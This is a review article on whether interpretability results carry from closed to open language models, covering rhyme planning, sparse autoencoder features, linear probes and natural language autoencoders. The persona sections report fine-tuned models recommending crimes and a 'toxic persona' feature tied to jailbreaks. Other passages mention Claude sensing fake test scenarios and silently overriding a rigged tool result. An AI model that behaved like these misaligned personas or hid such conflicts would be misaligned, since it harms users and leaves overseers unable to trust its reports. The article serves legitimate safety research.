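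A coding error also affected an earlier Jacopin paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, which described its results as a replication of the Claude experiment. Its code read activations from the wrong side of the MLP, which made three rhyme features appear active just before the rhyming word. With the error fixed, all three had a strength of exactly zero. The error did not affect the steering results, which depend on the directions that features write, not on when the features fire.

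### Why did the rhyme result not replicate?

The open models may be too small to plan ahead. Jacopin found no planning at the line break in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen found only traces at 14 billion. These results fit the explanation but cannot confirm it, because Claude differs from these models in more than size. For example, Jacopin tested base models, while Claude 3.5 Haiku is a chat model. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training method could matter. In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies the correct "an" even when the model failed to prepare for "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output must continue from its mistakes, which may reward planning.

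The patching test in Gemma 2 2B used no dictionary, so narrow dictionaries cannot explain its result. They could still have missed a plan in Llama or the small Qwen3 models. The choice of dictionary also changed the size of the steering effects. In Qwen3-0.6B, the highest probability for the same injected word was 0.009 with one dictionary and 0.0000015 with a wider one, so width alone does not explain the difference.

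Differences in protocol are harder to dismiss. Anthropic published no steering strengths, so Jacopin had to try eight, and the best one varied from 1 to 25. Letting the models write a whole line removed another difference. The most important remaining difference is how the researchers chose features. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from a finished rhyme to the features that caused it, whereas Jacopin searched for features whose directions favour rhyming words. Jacopin's method tends to find features that act on the next word and could miss a more abstract plan.

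Hanna and Ameisen partly fill this gap. They traced back from the rhyme, as Anthropic did, and still found little backward planning. The method of finding features is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for Qwen3. But their automatic search for rhyme features missed some, and they used single-layer transcoders, so their test also differed from Anthropic's.

The original claim may also be too broad, depending on how one reads it. Lindsey and colleagues present their findings as proof that a mechanism exists in one model, which results from Gemma or Qwen3 cannot refute. Their evidence that only the line break matters comes from a single poem, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on Claude. The Gemma and Qwen3 results do count against the claim that language models generally write rhymes by choosing the last word at the line break. Qwen3-14B often rhymes by another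 mechanism, and in Gemma 2 2B the line break had no detectable control over the rhyme.

Testing larger open models could help separate these explanations. The patching test needs no transcoder, so it can be run on any open model that rhymes reliably and fits the available hardware. If the line break began to control the rhyme above some size within one model family, that would favour size as the explanation. If it never did, even in open models as capable as Claude 3.5 Haiku, differences in training would become a more likely explanation.

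## Do features tied to safety-relevant behaviour hold up in other models?

Anthropic and OpenAI have found features in their closed models that seem related to deception and other unsafe behaviour, and outside researchers have looked for similar ones in open models. The methods have mostly carried over to open models. OpenAI's "persona" features are the best evidence that features with similar meanings have similar effects in different models. But none of these studies ran a closed model and an open one on the same text to check whether the matching features activate together.

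### Repeating the Claude 3 Sonnet results on Llama

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, dangerous content, power-seeking and sycophancy, and showed that steering with such features changes the model's output. They warned against reading too much into the existence of these features, since a model can have a feature for lying without producing lies.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested the basic claims on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, using one residual stream dictionary for each of the 32 layers. Their main example is a layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the closer a sentence came to the subject of coffee. When they turned the feature up, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee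 instead of a margarita. Features for regret and for hypothetical statements also behaved as their labels suggested.

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it did little. Even in the middle layers, the results depended on the strength:

| Feature's label | Prompt | No steering | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of tennis | My favorite sport is | Baseball | Soccer at strength 1, tennis at 2 |
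| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | A margarita | Coffee at strength 5, hot tea at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

Some features also fired on the wrong things. One from layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee" but responds to the token "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned this feature down and gave Llama a prompt about a funeral, Llama wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labeled as being about Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals", and one for exposure to hazards fired on exposure in photography. Another, whose label mentions climate change, fired on 97% of all tokens.

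These failures do not refute the findings on Claude. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary has 1,024 times as many features as each of these Llama dictionaries, and a smaller dictionary has fewer features with which to separate hazards from photography. Some of the errors may come from the labels, which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote, rather than the features. The coffin feature is also near the end of the model, where token-specific features are less surprising, though the Morocco and exposure features come from layer 18.

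Ronge and colleagues looked for failures, while Templeton and colleagues chose their most detailed examples for clarity, so neither set of examples shows how often features fail. The Llama examples are about everyday subjects rather than deception or power-seeking, so the study does not test whether Llama has Claude's safety-related features. It does support the view that sparse autoencoders yield some features that people can name and steer with in both models. Ronge and colleagues assume that different models learn similar features, because they had no access to Claude to check.

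### Persona features in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training. For example, after OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer. Their procedure has four steps:

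1. Run 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and measure how much each feature's average strength rises.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that rise most.
3. Steer the original model with each one, and keep the features that cause the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Check that turning them down reduces misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
4. Read the texts on which the remaining features fire most strongly.

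Ten features remained. The most powerful, "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also fires on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get past a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns many kinds of character during pretraining. A toxic character is more likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening that character helps the model fit the fine-tuning data. But this also strengthens the character's other habits, and the model starts to recommend crimes.

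The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when just 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared on the test only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case, because they already knew which behaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

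### Persona features in open models

Arditi and Chen had already reported similar features in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the test to four instruction-tuned models. They used Arditi and Chen's dictionaries for Qwen and Llama, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B, and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 27B.

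They fine-tuned some copies of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and other copies on good answers about the same subjects. Comparing the two removes changes that come from the subject alone. They then read the labels of the features that differed most and chose 25 to 39 candidates per model for steering. A language model judged 240 answers from each version, and the table counts only steering that left at least 90% of answers coherent.

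| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | Candidates that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers with the best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% to 35% | 9 of 29 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% to 28% | 7 of 39 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% to 27% | 4 of 33 | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% to 27% | 5 of 25 | 16% |

In both Gemma models, steering with one feature caused more misalignment than any of the fine-tuning did. Steering in general does not explain this. Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 random features, drawn from the features that had changed most. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the random features' highest misalignment rates averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen candidates. They give no such averages for Gemma 3 27B, which had the most striking result.

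Turning features down gave less consistent results. One Gemma 2 feature reduced misaligned answers to about 1% for all three subjects, but the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably suppress it. Turning up a Gemma 2 feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers after the medical fine-tuning from 27.5% to 1.25%. A feature can therefore reduce misalignment without having caused it, so evidence that a feature suppresses misalignment reveals less about the cause than it first seems to.

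### Are they the same persona?

The open models changed much as GPT-4o did. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. The strongest feature in Gemma 3 27B closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona feature. It fires on attempts to put the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, and turning it up made Gemma call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans.

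In the other models, the strongest features have less similar labels: "Prescriptive Gender Morality" in Gemma 2, "Propagandistic Praise" in Llama and "Machiavellian Strategist" in Qwen. The models may represent bad characters differently, or their dictionaries may split the same representation into different features. The selection of features also favoured resemblance to GPT-4o, because Vetter and colleagues gave priority to labels about jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, as the earlier studies had. They could easily have missed a feature that caused misalignment but had an innocuous label.

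Three of the four effective Llama features and one of the five effective Qwen features also appear in Arditi and Chen's results. Both studies used the same dictionaries, so the overlap shows that two different searches can find the same features, but not that the features would reappear in a retrained dictionary. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 could be used to test that for the jailbreak feature in Gemma 3.

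Vetter and colleagues also tested whether text linked to a feature in one model affects another model. They found the web documents that most strongly activated Gemma 3's jailbreak feature and had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on them. After training on these, Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% after training on text based on one of its own features. Gemma 3 reached only 5.8% with text based on Gemma 2's feature, compared with 10.4% with text based on its own. Text based on random documents produced misaligned answers about 4% of the time in both models at the highest learning rate. This suggests the two features relate to similar content, though the transfer from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 was weak.

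These experiments give stronger evidence that the features play the same causal role across models than that they represent the same concept. Every model tested has a feature related to bad characters that makes the whole model misbehave. An outsider who had studied only Gemma 3 would have been right to expect such a feature in GPT-4o, but could not have predicted exactly when it fires. The results also do not show that the early warning would work elsewhere, because Vetter and colleagues did not vary the share of harmful data.

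### Labels that fail in another language

A feature whose label is accurate for English text can still miss the same content in another language. This matters for transfer because researchers often match features across models by their labels or by when they fire on English text. Two features that match perfectly by either method could still behave differently on a threat written in Serbian.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without changing a word. The experiment included 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with reworded versions that native speakers checked. The main model was Gemma 3 27B with Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of 16,384 features.

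Karne first compared the features active at the end of each sentence, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{features active on both texts}}{\text{features active on at least one}}$$

An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation had an average index of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If 15 features are active on each text, the translation pair shares about eight features and the unrelated pair shares three or four. Serbian text in its two alphabets had an index of 0.73. So the dictionaries have features that respond to meaning across languages. Karne found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

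Karne then selected features that fired on both the English sentence and the reworded Russian one, and whose labels described content. The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
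| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The order of the columns roughly follows how common each form is likely to be in web text, so training data is a plausible cause.

The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than it looks, because Karne chose features that had already fired on the English and Russian versions. That choice does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, whose miss rates differ by a third at layer 53. Checking only the end of the sentence may also make the features look less reliable than they would be in a monitor that checks every token.

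The same order appeared in Gemma 3 1B and 12B, and the Cyrillic disadvantage again grew in later layers. This suggests that a flaw in labels can persist across model sizes within a family. Karne did not test the labels outside Gemma. A flagship might do better, since Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features across languages than a smaller Anthropic model, but an outsider could not assume that from an English label.

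### Do safety interventions affect only their target?

Suppressing a feature is useful for safety only if it changes the intended behaviour without damaging much else. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this for refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, using public dictionaries for three sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B. In each model, they compared removing a set of refusal-related features with dense steering, which pushes activations along a single direction calculated without a dictionary.

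A method that changes the activations more than another will probably have a larger effect, even if it is no more precise. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the methods when both changed the activations by similar amounts. They also counted an unsafe answer only if it was coherent, since an automated judge may label gibberish unsafe.

When Luo and colleagues applied both methods at the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, the dense method had more effect than the sparse features at every level they tested. The features had seemed to have more effect for the same amount of change when they acted at one layer and the dense method acted at every layer. The features also had a large advantage on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but the team tested only the all-layer version of the dense method on those models, so the difference in layers may explain that advantage too.

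Gemma 2 2B gave a different result again. Removing the features lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 44 to 50 percentage points more than dense steering did. Many of its apparently unsafe answers also failed to do what was requested. At one setting, one judge counted 48% of answers as both unsafe and coherent, while a second judge, which checked whether answers did what was requested, counted less than 1%.

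General tests can also miss the damage. Removing a large random set of features from Gemma 2 9B barely changed its score on a test of broad knowledge but cut its mathematics score from 70% to 38%.

Even when the technique runs on every model, its precision has to be measured on each one. The 2B Gemma model would have been a poor guide to the 9B model, and the gap between those two is much smaller than the gap between Gemma and a flagship. Luo and colleagues also show that the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion on a single model, so a developer and an outsider comparing results would first have to agree on a baseline.

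### Testing Anthropic's workspace on open models

The Jacobian lens is a newer technique that does not use a dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to read a small set of representations that, they argue, Claude models keep available for reasoning and for describing in words. They call this set a workspace, after a theory of consciousness in neuroscience.

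The lens measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over many texts and over the current and later tokens:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. In safety tests on Claude, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise an artificial scenario. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

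Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review the work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a replication he ran with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They found similar results in tests with several languages and with misspelled words. Changing the active concept had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported, and telling Qwen to think about something had a moderate effect on what the lens showed.

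Other results did not carry over. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". If so, replacing "France" in the middle layers should be an especially good way to change the answer. This was true of Claude, but in Qwen, replacing "Paris" directly worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy to require two steps. The arithmetic and poetry tests also failed, much as other researchers failed to find Claude's rhyme-planning circuit in open models. Nanda considers experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities plausible explanations.

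The Qwen team also found a new pattern, in which the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. Steering away from these tokens made Qwen more likely to miss a pun, as when it treated "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as advice about nutrition. An English vocabulary may have no single token for this idea, so a standard lens could miss it in another model even if the model represents it.

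The method also needs little data or compute to apply to a new model. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts, but the Qwen replication used 25. A quick version for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B took about an hour on eight GPUs and seemed to work, though the team did not check it closely. Nanda wants to replicate the lens to use in auditing Gemini.

Elie's *J-space, open models* describes further tests on open models. An AI model, Fable, ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote most of the informal article. Elie says everything except a personal introduction is "vibe coded" and claims no expertise in the field, so these results need independent confirmation.

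One of them compares the lens between models. For each model, it takes the directions $V$ for 4,096 common tokens and makes a table of how they relate to each other, $K = VV^\top$. It then measures the similarity of two models' tables:

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B \rangle}{\lVert K_A \rVert\,\lVert K_B \rVert}$$

Rotating all the directions together doesn't change the table. Two lenses fitted separately to the same model had a similarity of 0.997, while lenses for different models at matching depths had similarities of about 0.5 to 0.7. Refitting therefore accounts for almost none of the difference between models, which is an advantage over sparse autoencoders. But the score only compares how token directions are arranged, and two models with similar arrangements could still use those directions differently.

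Elie also tested how long a change in the middle layers keeps affecting later output. One might expect a lasting effect if those layers act as a workspace that holds ideas in mind. In one Qwen model, the effect after 96 tokens was 56% of the effect after 12 tokens when the texts were 128 tokens long, but only 26% when they were 4,096 tokens long, so much of the apparent persistence came from using short texts.

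Neither Nanda nor Elie repeated the safety tests that Anthropic ran on Claude. The open-model results support the view that the method works across models and that the models share some structure. But neither tested whether the lens would reveal when an open model internally represents a scenario as possibly fake without mentioning this in its output.

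## Are these dictionaries useful enough to be worth publishing?

Gemma Scope 2 was expensive to produce. Whether it was worth the money depends on what people can do with the dictionaries that they couldn't do for less. Some of the most discouraging evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which has published more dictionaries than any other AI developer.

### Dictionaries against linear probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler tool at detecting harmful requests. They had reasoned that if dictionaries will one day help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already help with some ordinary task.

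The simpler tool was a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation $x$:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and offset $b$ to labeled examples, here harmful and harmless prompts. The dictionary version replaced $x$ with the strengths of a few chosen features. Smith and colleagues expected this version to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs is less able to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

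The test used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and harmless prompts. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. Another 3,850 prompts, drawn from different collections, used jailbreaks and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful that were not in the training set.

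The linear probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single feature could fit even the training set. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

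The dictionary also lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the real activations, but less than 0.002 lower on familiar ones. The remaining gap is harder to explain. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may have failed to learn the right ones.

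Smith and colleagues would not have changed course over one task, but other groups were getting similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared dictionary-based probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 tasks and found that the dictionaries gave no consistent advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between two sets of raw activations scored 84.5, while the dictionary version of the same method scored 42.3. The two versions acted at different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap.

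The DeepMind team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. But it still expected them to help in investigating puzzling failures.

### Why Google published another suite

Nine months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2. In the announcement, the team acknowledges the change in priorities and says it still hopes the suite will be useful to others. It recommends the dictionaries for steering, tracing a behaviour to particular features, building attribution graphs, and examining directions already found with a supervised method such as a probe. In the last case, the dictionary helps to explain what the probe has learned.

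The disappointing project also improved the new suite, Gemma Scope 2, which uses both chat training and a frequency penalty. Smith and colleagues had found that dictionaries for chat models work better after some training on the model's own replies, and they had tested a penalty on features that fire too often. If one feature fires on 20% of tokens and 20 others fire on 1% each, the single feature adds as much to L0 as the other 20 combined (0.2), so the usual penalty is the same for both. A penalty on squared frequencies would be 0.04 for the single feature and 0.002 for the other 20 combined.

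Dictionaries had one clear success in the March project. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to discover that only the harmless collection contained questions. Without this discovery, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut, so the published comparison somewhat understates the value of dictionaries. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find such dataset flaws without a dictionary by reading the texts to which a linear probe gave the highest scores.

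Smith and colleagues point out that this kind of check does not require a dictionary for the model that will eventually use the data. Google could use Gemma's features to find a flaw in a set of prompts, fix it, and train a probe for Gemini on the corrected set. The correction would help even if Gemini shared none of Gemma's features, because the flaw is in the prompts.

### What Alibaba does with its dictionaries

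*Qwen-Scope* makes the most detailed case for practical use. The Qwen Team tried using its dictionaries for evaluation, classification and training, and compared the results with baselines of varying strength.

The first application estimates how many of a benchmark's questions are redundant. The direct way is to test many models and see how few questions are enough to rank them correctly. The Qwen Team instead counts which features fire on each question. If $c_n$ is the average share of a benchmark's features that $n$ random questions activate, and $|F|$ is the total number of features the benchmark activates, then

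$$\text{redundancy} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{|F|}$$

Suppose a benchmark has three questions. Two activate features 1 and 2, and the third activates features 1 and 3. The redundancy is (0.67 + 0.89 + 1) / 3 = 0.85. If each question instead activated two features that no other question activated, the redundancy would be (0.33 + 0.67 + 1) / 6 = 0.33.

Across 17 benchmarks, this measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the direct measure, which the team computed from 26 model checkpoints. But both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, and the team did not report how well size alone would predict the direct measure. The team gives some counterexamples, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that is smaller than another benchmark but more redundant, but a few examples cannot show how much the features add beyond size.

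The toxicity classifier flags a text if any of a few selected features fires on any token. On a balanced English test, it reached an F1 score above 0.90, compared with 0.67 for calling every text toxic. Features chosen on English also worked fairly well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Using a tenth of the original labeled examples gave about 99% of the performance. The team did not compare the classifier with a linear probe, the baseline that had beaten dictionaries at Google.

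The third application, writing new safety training data, has better controls. The team looked for safety-related features that the existing data never activated, then had a language model write examples that would activate them. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on several mixtures:

| Safety training examples | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
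| 4,000 real, 4,000 unguided synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-guided | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The feature-guided mixture of 8,000 examples came close to the accuracy of a data set 15 times as large. But all of the gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and attacks succeeded slightly more often. A developer worried mainly about misuse might prefer one of the other mixtures of the same size.

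The dictionaries also helped to reduce code-switching, in which a model suddenly writes in the wrong language. In five open models, the score of a Chinese-language feature rose over the tokens before an unwanted switch to Chinese. The team therefore added a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalises Chinese features on text in other languages:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s \text{ReLU}(z_s(x) - \alpha_s)\Big]$$

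Here $z_s(x)$ is the score of feature $s$ before the encoder zeroes out weak features, and $\alpha_s$ is its usual average in that language. With the larger training set, the feature penalty cut the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that slipped into Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%. Adding reinforcement learning to ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 0.66%, and a simpler penalty cut it to 0.53%. The advantage nearly disappeared in Qwen3-8B, where the rate fell from 0.96% to 0.66% with the feature penalty and to 0.70% with either alternative. In one test of switching to Russian, reinforcement learning did slightly better than the feature penalty.

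The last application addresses endless repetition, which is too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to correct well. In each group of sampled answers, the Qwen Team used repetition features to steer one answer into repeating itself, and the model learned to avoid such answers. Repetition fell much faster and further than with standard training in Qwen3 models of 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The 30B model's score on multilingual mathematics also rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% under standard training, but the 8B model became about two points worse at following instructions. A simpler control would be to create the bad answers by copying a sentence repeatedly, which requires no dictionary.

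The two training methods in *Qwen-Scope* are its best argument for publishing dictionaries. They beat real alternatives in most comparisons, and anyone who fine-tunes an open Qwen model can use them.

### Linear probes in Gemini

Google has also used probes on a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on the model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Four of the paper's seven authors also worked on the March 2025 report.

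The best probes were about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They cost so little because they reuse activations that Gemini has already computed while processing the prompt. A system that sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of cases where the probe's score was inconclusive made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. The findings informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

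That took more work than the Gemma result had suggested. Existing probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because many of them average scores over tokens, which dilutes a brief harmful passage. If one token in a 1,000-token prompt scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that use the highest score from any single token or short window of text. These probes still did little against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through.

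The method carried over from Gemma to Gemini, but its near-perfect accuracy on unfamiliar prompts did not. The tasks also differed, and cyberattack requests are especially hard to tell from legitimate security work. A trained probe cannot be moved directly to another model because its weights are specific to the activations of the model it was trained on.

Developers have little reason to publish probes for open models, because anyone with suitable labeled examples can train one. A linear probe for Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights and an offset, while a dictionary with 131,072 features for the same activation has about 940 million parameters. The main thing outsiders lack for training a probe is the labeled examples.

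### Describing activations in English

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, replace the list of features with a written explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the error

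$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a better reconstruction. Both models first practise on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, a problem similar to the code-switching that the Qwen Team suppressed using its features. The NLA explanations suggested that Claude kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This helped the team find a cause in faulty training data, where someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

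Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the rhyme about the starving rabbit. The NLA's explanation for Opus 4.6 at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in that explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation at the line break. When they added it at high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. Evidence of planning at the line break now comes from two Claude models and two methods, so the original result is less likely to be a quirk of one dictionary. This evidence does not explain why smaller open models behave differently.

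The NLA's explanations often contain false details, and longer training did not reduce the rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check important claims with other methods. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph built from dictionary features, the older method, supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active before Claude called the tool.

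Anthropic also tested whether AI agents with NLAs could find the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour. According to a summary by Noqta, the agents succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines.

Anthropic has trained NLAs on at least four closed Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and on open models such as Gemma 3 27B. But an NLA for a flagship would be hard to publish, because both of its parts start as copies of the model they explain. Releasing the verbalizer would amount to releasing a modified copy of the flagship, whereas a sparse autoencoder does not contain the language model's weights. NLAs are also large. For Gemma 3 27B, the two parts would total roughly 45 billion parameters if the NLA explained a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, as at least three of the Claude NLAs do.

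### Are the model's own neurons enough?

Researchers built dictionaries because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret, but several recent studies question that premise. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applied standard dictionary tests to ordinary MLP neurons. On a test of finding known concepts in a few units, Gemma 2 2B's neurons scored 0.83 and its Gemma Scope autoencoder scored 0.85. But a model with random weights scored 0.80, so this test can barely distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

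*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* provides more direct evidence. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 public transcoders for features whose encoder row and output direction both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, these near-copies made up 6% of the dictionary but 58% of feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, they made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of activations. The share rises partly because a larger model has more neurons, while the dictionary's width stays the same.

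The near-copies of neurons are also the most reproducible features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on Gemma 3 4B with different seeds. At the narrowest width, 78% of the features that appeared in both transcoders were near-copies of neurons. At a width of one million, only about 22,000 features appeared in both, which is close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480 if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

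Transcoders still reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately and are much better at picking out specific phrases. Of 1,500 two-word phrases, 75.6% had a transcoder feature that fired most strongly on the phrase itself, while almost none had such a neuron. But the strongest neurons (about 64 of them), with a small learned correction, preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did.

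In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues more broadly that the early evidence for superposition was misread and that most neurons have an understandable function. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function when positive and negative activations were counted separately. Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages also depend on how many weak activations are counted.

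*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random, which makes the task easy. A description that separates a passage about Colorado from a random one might not separate it from a passage about Utah.

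If neurons are good enough units of analysis, outsiders already have them in an open model's weights, and a developer would help them more by publishing neuron descriptions than by training another transcoder. Researchers comparing two models would still have to match one model's neurons to the other's.

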